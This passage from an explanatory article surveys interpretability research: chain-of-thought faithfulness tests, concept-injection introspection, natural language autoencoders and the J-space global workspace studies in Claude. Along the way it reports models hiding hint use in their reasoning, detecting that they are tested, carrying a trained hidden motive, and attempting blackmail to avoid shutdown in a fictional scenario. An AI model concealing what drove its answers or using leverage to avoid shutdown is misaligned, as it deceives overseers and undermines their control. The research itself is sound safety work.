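The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = hint-driven answers whose chain acknowledges the hint / all hint-driven answers

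Chen and colleagues published the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They also found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the extra training in reasoning.

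Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five of the six kinds added text to the question, and in 10,276 cases these hints changed a model's answer to the hinted one. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. As a check, Young also searched the chains for telltale phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the rates for six of the models and the overall rate for all 12.

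| Model | Rate, single judge | Rate, phrase search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39%, 59% and 75% in three versions of the same test. Young suggests that the last figure is higher than Chen's because the hints were more explicit, the judge counted more statements as acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The scoring method matters just as much. For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel gave a rate of 97% across the 12 models, while the single judge gave 54%. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but then claims to have reached the answer independently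 would pass the phrase search but might fail the judge.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to the single judge, they acknowledged a hint that claimed to come from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time. The second figure may be low partly because a model can switch answers by chance. The sixth hint, which only moved the target to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If chance alone produced that many under the earlier-conversation hint, they would make up 29% of its 650 cases, and a truthful chain of thought would have no influence from the hint to acknowledge in those cases.

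Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a cruder count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Chains of thought can mislead even without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question is reversed. At least one of those arguments can't be what decided its answers. Models trained to reason contradicted themselves less often than others, but they still did so.

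A model's answer depends more on its chain of thought when the problem requires one. A hint that gives away the answer's letter can change the answer within a single pass through the network, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it. A long calculation may need more steps than one pass allows, and the answer then depends partly on the written steps. Researchers can test this by cutting a chain short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Young cites such experiments on Claude models, in which the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

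A chain of thought that openly relies on a hint is therefore good evidence that the hint affected the answer. If the chain doesn't mention a hint, that is only weak evidence that no such influence was present, since the single judge found that three in ten hint-driven answers came with chains that didn't mention the hint.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

It is hard to test what a model reports about its own activations, because text by people is full of descriptions of inner life that a model can imitate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known concept into the activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model received the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

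*v* = *h*(dust) − average *h*(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model read this message, he added a multiple of the pattern to its residual stream.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word for that concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model works out what has happened by reading its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied any injected thought, went on to say "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters" and only then reported something odd.

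Lindsey first published the results in 2025. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when researchers injected the pattern at a suitable strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without any injection, the versions of Claude in public use raised no false alarms in 100 trials. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. The same injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the successes can't come from a general tendency to say yes.

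The model failed in the other 80% or so of trials. With a weak injection, it usually reported nothing. With a strong one, the concept dominated its writing. For example, injecting "vegetables" led it to write "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had picked up the concept.

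Lindsey also ran an experiment much like the one with the switched photographs. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. If the researchers also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on those earlier activations, not just on the text of the conversation. But the reason it gave was made up, like the reasons people gave for choosing photographs they had not chosen.

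Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. They traced the ability mostly to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was odd but not what it was. The models tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. When a version of Claude Opus 4 with less training in refusal and honesty raised false alarms, "apple" was also one of its two most frequent answers. A model that can detect a disturbance but can't identify it may be naming a typical thing to think of, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants named a typical reason.

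The planting test is good evidence that a model's report can depend on its activations and not just on what people usually say about themselves. But it tests whether a model can report that a concept is present, and reporting how it reached an answer is harder. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller, who made the same distinction about people. He thought they are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process. A model might correctly report "Texas" while answering the Dallas question and still have no access to the steps that led from Dallas to Austin.

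### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can also train another network to describe a model's activations, instead of relying on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original numbers from the description alone.

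A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but people have to label its features, whereas these descriptions are already ordinary text. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error. The researchers measure success as

share rebuilt = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error from always guessing the average activation)

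where each error is an average of squared distances. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the two networks got it down to 0.15, the share rebuilt would be 0.70.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train both networks on another Claude model's summaries of the text each activation came from. This gives a share of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries matter because the score doesn't depend on whether the descriptions make sense. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" for every activation about anger, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Tuesday" back into those numbers. They would rebuild the activations from a false description. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

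To check for such a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The share rebuilt fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But a description can be readable and let the reconstructor rebuild the activation well, yet still be wrong. The reconstructor may ignore a false sentence, so the verbaliser receives little or no penalty for it. A false sentence may even help. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king the passage doesn't mention, and the name still points the reconstructor towards the right period. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

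Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report all these weaknesses or their effects. The descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce it. In the carrot couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model was working out.

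Researchers can test such a claim by intervening. In the same couplet, the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break. Opus wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" instead of its original line about a rabbit. The method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, but the result is evidence that the description captured something the model used.

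Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using its descriptions to check whether a model registers that it is being tested. The descriptions contained signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% from a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1% in real conversations. In the destructive-behaviour test, Claude never said that it suspected a test. The researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign, so the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. With 50 chances per transcript, a method that wrongly flagged one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts, so the comparison between tests and real use is more informative than either figure alone.

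In the second use, an automated auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions may leave out information that a model holds in a form it can't express. Researchers have separately identified a part of the activations, the J-space, that holds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Each description also covers only one activation at one point, so it can't show how one step led to the next. The descriptions are evidence of what a model may be representing, but researchers need another method to confirm it.

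In one such case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and that it outweighed the feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result.

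## Do language models have anything like deliberate human thought?

People work some things out silently, as Claude did with the rigged code tool. Someone who does a sum in their head can usually say what they were calculating, but not how they recognised the digits. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had found a "surprisingly human-like" division of this kind in Claude, between information the model uses for deliberate reasoning and a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers took the comparison from a theory of human consciousness.

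### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work at the same time and mostly in isolation. They do jobs such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and controlling movement. The brain selects a piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, and a person is conscious of whatever the brain is broadcasting. For example, someone who smells burning can name the smell, remember the toast and get up to turn off the grill, because the information has reached the processors for speech, memory and movement.

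Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how neurons might do this. They suggested that cells with long fibres, most common in the prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex, amplify the selected information and share it across the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this process that experimenters look for.

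One sign is ignition. When a person consciously sees something, activity in the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas suddenly rises about a quarter of a second after it appears, then sustains itself. A stimulus too faint to notice produces only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the response can be large on some trials and small on others, with little in between, even though the stimulus is the same each time.

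The other sign is limited capacity. People concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit, and attending to one stimulus can delay awareness of the next by hundreds of milliseconds.

The theory has had mixed results in its largest test, in which the Cogitate consortium compared it with a rival, integrated information theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the work in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system act on one another as a whole, and it locates human consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped to design the experiments, which used fMRI, electrodes inside the skull, and sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields. *An open multi-center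 MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* reports that each method had its own group of participants and that all the groups did the same task.

According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium tested 256 people and did not fully confirm the central prediction of either global workspace theory or integrated information theory. If the workspace updates whenever the content of consciousness changes, the prefrontal cortex should ignite both when an image appears and when it disappears. Prefrontal sites responded strongly when an image appeared but did not ignite when it disappeared, although other parts of the brain responded clearly then. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, which the consortium did not find. Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. In *Protocol for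 testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

A language model that fits workspace theory therefore fits a leading but disputed account of how people think.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in Claude, starting from the fact that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. According to Anthropic's summary, they wanted to find the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to say a given word at some point, though not necessarily next. The researchers work for Anthropic and studied its models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weights of these models are not public, so outsiders can't repeat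 the main experiments on them.

The method begins with the residual stream at one layer and one token. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number there would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. A table from one text would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever is peculiar to that text, so the researchers average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

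*J* = average of ∂*H*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*) over all the texts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of numbers at position *t* in the layer under study, *H*(*t′*) is the list at position *t′* in the final layer, and ∂ marks a very small change. Each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation *h*, the researchers apply the Jacobian lens:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

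Multiplying by *J* translates the activation into the form it would typically take in the final layer. The norm step rescales the result. *W* is the model's own table for turning its final list into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers in its residual stream. In the final layer, the first number stands for "ant" and the second for "spider". At some middle layer the roles are reversed, so *J* swaps the two numbers, turning an activation of (3, 0.5) into (0.5, 3). Leaving out the rescaling, the Jacobian lens then gives "spider" a share of 92%. An older method, the logit lens, skips *J* and treats the middle layer as if it were the final one, so it gives "ant" the 92%. In Claude the two methods agree in the last layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens produces readable words where the logit lens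 produces fragments.

For each token, the lens also defines a pattern of activation at each layer, which in the example is the first number for "spider". There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in the residual stream, so adding up enough of these patterns could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of them can produce:

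*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ

The *v*'s are the patterns for *k* tokens, and the *a*'s are their strengths, which can't be negative. The researchers usually limit *k* to 25 because they found that about 25 patterns are active at once. The J-space part of an activation is the combination closest to that activation. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

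Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers give the next token. Readings from the layers in between often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, when Claude read buggy code, the readings indicated that it had noticed the bug.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They took readings from the model's layers partway through the word "crookedly". The readings were "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying. When Claude was not told to think about a calculation, the answer almost never appeared in the readings.

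This looks like a person doing mental arithmetic while writing, but Claude's control is weaker. In a further test, the researchers only mentioned the sum, without asking Claude to think about it, and the answer still appeared in the J-space on most trials. Telling Claude to concentrate on the sum added only a little. Telling it that the sum was irrelevant reduced the answer's presence, but telling it not to think about the sum hardly reduced it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

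In a test with 40 concepts, Claude copied a sentence while trying not to think of a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the readings on 93% of trials, and "damn" appeared on 82%. In the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, they appeared on 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to people noticing their own errors. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because they haven't shown that the words result from the failure itself and not just from the instruction.

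### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers then intervened on the J-space to see whether Claude's answers would change. They measured how strongly an activation contained the patterns for two tokens, then swapped the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged.

Researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readings, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

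To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues built patterns for concepts without using the lens. They split each pattern into its J-space part and the rest, then repeated the swaps with each part. In one test they asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and in another they asked it two-step questions.

| What the swap had to change | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the rest | Swapping the rest, with the J-space held fixed |
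| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The item Claude names (new item among its five likeliest answers) | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer to a two-step question (new answer likeliest) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the patterns in the first test and roughly 10% to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The last column matters because later layers can recompute a concept from the rest of the activation and put it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, little of the effect remained.

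The same concept can serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it calculates with patterns other than those for number words.

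The clearest evidence for a division between deliberate and automatic processing comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They gave Claude Spanish passages that never name the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations while it read a question about the passage. Claude then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about as often in every task, so its presence did not mean that Claude was using it. The pattern held across eight passages.

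In another experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where Claude broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude needs the count for both tasks but brings it into the J-space only when it has to report it or calculate with it. Similarly, people can walk downstairs without counting the steps and start counting if someone asks how many there are.

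### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest token patterns. They kept the patterns for the ten tokens Claude was most likely to write next, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from giving its answer.

Claude still wrote fluently after the removal, and its predictions for ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-step questions. The strongest version of the removal cut its accuracy on those questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. Claude remained almost as good at judging whether a review was positive, spotting ungrammatical sentences and finding an answer in a passage. It did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

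Claude's performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think this is because the model doesn't need to hold the steps in the J-space if it writes them down.

The boundary between automatic and deliberate tasks is less clear than these examples suggest. Removing the J-space hardly affected Claude's performance on a multiple-choice knowledge test but badly affected its performance on a trivia quiz in which it had to come up with the answers. Gurnee and colleagues propose defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but this would make the finding that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. The language and line-width experiments are better evidence because they involved the same information in both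 kinds of task.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a harder test, based on experiments in which people have to hold back an obvious response. In one example, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the pattern for France from the later layers of the workspace made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from the earlier layers left Claude able to name France, but Claude also said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Claude seems to need the early representation to hold the word back. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates suppress habitual responses.

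The J-space can also contain considerations that affect a choice. In a fictional test, Claude read emails revealing an executive's affair and the executive's plan to shut Claude down. Words such as "leverage" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before Claude replied. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction, Claude attempted it in 13 runs, or 7%. The share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned that the scenario was a test also fell from 71% to 3%. But removing a word's pattern makes the model less likely to write the word, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of silent suspicion from the effect of suspicion that Claude writes down.

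### How close the likeness is to the brain

Unlike the studies that predict brain scans from activations, this work compares how the two systems are organised. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They see several likenesses to the human workspace:

- The model can report what is in the J-space.
- The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents.
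- Many parts of the network can read it.
- The model uses it for deliberate reasoning, while routine processing goes on outside it.

They also list important differences, some of which led to new experiments.

| | People, according to Dehaene and Naccache | Claude's J-space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | One thing at a time in the workspace, and three or four in working memory | About 25 token patterns, but only a few separate ideas |
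| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | Sharp in one experiment, but not fully demonstrated |
| Keeping information active | Loops between brain areas | No loops within a pass, only through the text the model writes |
| Physical basis | Probably cells with long fibres | Patterns spread over the same units as everything else |
| Access to the past | Depends on memory | Every earlier token is available at once |
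| Body | A place in the world, and signals of pleasure and pain | None |
| Lasting memory | Records of past events | A conversation doesn't change the weights |

To measure capacity, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals Claude had not read yet. Claude seems to have been holding the idea of animals, which the lens picks up as many separate words. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

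To test for ignition, they blended two country names into a single input:

input = (1 − *α*) × country B + *α* × country A

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised *α* from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from B to A. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space starts to hold readable words, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. The response to an even blend also tended to favour one country or the other, depending on the sentence. This resembles the brain's response to a stimulus at the threshold. But activations as a whole jumped almost as sharply as their J-space part, so the jump may come from how the middle layers work in general.

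Activity in the brain can loop for as long as a thought lasts, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may play the role of successive moments in the brain. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 each reached the top of the readings at a later layer than the one before. But a calculation too long for one pass through the layers would need a chain of thought, whereas people can continue a thought without putting it into words.

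Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the J-space carries information across a delay. In a preliminary experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" might always end with "river". Removing the J-space made it harder for Claude to predict the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent. People seem to need to be aware of the first of two events to learn to connect them when they are a second or two apart, but they can learn to connect overlapping events without that awareness.

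Their assessment isn't fully independent. Anthropic invited it and discussed drafts with them, and the result supports a theory they helped develop. Dehaene also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft. But their suggestions led to tests that could have produced evidence against the theory, such as the one in which Claude had to avoid naming a country.

### Replications and objections

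*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's collection of invited responses, includes one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They are convinced that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, in which what is already there affects what can enter next. Separate mechanisms might make different kinds of information available, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. Knowing how information gets into the J-space would settle this, but Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know.

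Butlin and colleagues also point out that a workspace in the full sense of the theory connects specialised modules, and nobody has shown that Claude has any. They add that the lens may exaggerate how widely the model broadcasts the J-space. Because the lens selects patterns for their effect on later output, it is likely to find ones with large effects throughout the network, even if each works in its own way.

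The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a stronger version of this objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He argues that workspace theory, reduced to its minimum, is only a theory of what a system can report, which he considers scientifically trivial. AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his other complaints, including that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure.

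Hoel is right that the link between the J-space and what a model reports is partly built in, because the lens finds patterns that lead to words. But the definition doesn't guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change the model's count of legs, or that the model will go on writing Spanish after a swap that makes it say the text is French. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the logit lens is useful, but in their comparisons, removing the patterns found by the Jacobian lens changed the answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing those found by the logit lens.

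Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had an early draft and tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, averaged over only 25 texts. Their results were mixed:

- Swapping a concept had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect.
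- Tests on several languages and on spelling mistakes worked.
- Tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker than Claude.
- On two-step questions, swapping the middle step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better.

The last result suggests an explanation without intermediate reasoning. If the pattern for "Paris" is roughly the pattern for "France" plus one for "capital city", changing France to China would shift the answer directly towards Beijing. Nanda thinks this probably explains the Qwen result, since the facts Qwen could handle were mostly easy pairs of this kind. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so Nanda doubts that the explanation applies to Claude. The commentary concludes that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but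 takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

In a new finding from the Qwen experiments, the readings on ambiguous sentences contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". When the team weakened these patterns, the model was more likely to miss a pun such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and reply with nutrition advice. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, partly because changing activations this way can simply make a model perform worse.

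Others have since tried the method on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example, and *JLence* is a new implementation that runs on a Mac with models of up to 9 billion weights. In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath describes a test on a 70-billion-weight Llama model that split concepts into J-space and non-J-space parts and injected each separately. The non-J-space parts affected the model's behavior, but it denied noticing them. This fits the division Gurnee and colleagues describe.

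### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues' claim is about access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished from phenomenal consciousness in 1995. A mental state is access conscious if its information is available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences that feel like something, such as pain or the sight of red. The J-space experiments concern access to information and do not settle whether Claude has any experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

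Dehaene and Naccache think the question will disappear once scientists can explain in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information. On their view, being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, though its sense of self is probably very unlike a person's.

Butlin and colleagues consider the J-space the strongest evidence of consciousness yet found by looking inside a language model, but they remain very uncertain whether these models have experiences. One reason is that scientists developed workspace theory mostly by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people. That comparison can't show whether experience also depends on something both kinds of processing share, such as living cells or a body to look after. If it does, a machine could have a perfect workspace without experiencing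 anything.

Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't resolve this. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space and asked for a stream of consciousness, Claude wrote about itself in a flatter, more mechanical way. But it did the same when describing how a person might feel on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to help Claude write about feelings in general.

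Another experiment made Claude begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. Gurnee and colleagues call this an objection that the model does not voice. Butlin and colleagues note that thinking that something is bad differs from feeling bad, and in people, pain and emotion seem to involve more than thoughts one could put into words.

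## Are the parts that researchers name the parts the network uses?

Each pattern in Claude's J-space is named by the token it belongs to in the model's vocabulary. Researchers have to label most other features themselves, and each label is a hypothesis. If the twenty texts that activate a feature most strongly are all about baseball, the label "baseball" fits, but so do "American sports" and "accounts of games". Researchers have to try new texts to distinguish between these labels.

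A label may also describe when a feature is active but not what the network does with it. Or the feature may be a product of the method that found it, not a part of the network. The claim that features are the basic units of neural networks goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI's interpretability team. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* calls this claim speculative.

### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

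Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the usual quality checks to networks that had learned nothing. They took models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the random and the original networks, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a test called fuzzing:

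1. A Llama model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a description of it.
2. The researchers mark tokens in some further texts. In some of these texts the marked tokens did activate the feature, and in others they didn't.
3. The model uses the description to pick out the texts with the right tokens marked.

The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1. In the largest model tested, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of both kinds of network with broadly similar accuracy. In the smallest model, features from the random networks scored lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

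A random network can do this well because it treats each token consistently. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same list of numbers, even random weights will turn it into a distinctive pattern. The autoencoder can find a feature for that pattern, and the description "the word Tuesday" scores well. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random list each time a token appeared, so "Tuesday" never entered as the same list twice. The scores fell almost to chance.

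The features did differ in another way, which Heap and colleagues measured with

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

where the *p*'s are the shares of a feature's activation that fall on each distinct token. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features stand for topics or ideas. In the random networks the entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

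Earlier research on chess networks had found a much clearer difference between trained and random networks, with autoencoders extracting far more meaningful structure from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and already matches a concept, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

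This is strong evidence against relying on the scores, but it doesn't mean that features in trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same random baseline routinely. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in Claude with California ones, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A random network would fail this kind of test because it has no correct answer to change.

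### Several ways to divide the same activations

An autoencoder can rebuild a network's activations perfectly and still split them into different parts than the network does. Suppose every activation combines a colour, red or blue, with a shape, square or circle. Each colour and each shape has its own arrow of length 1, at right angles to the others. An autoencoder with four features could learn these four arrows. It would rebuild a red square with two features at strength 1, so the penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, would be 2.

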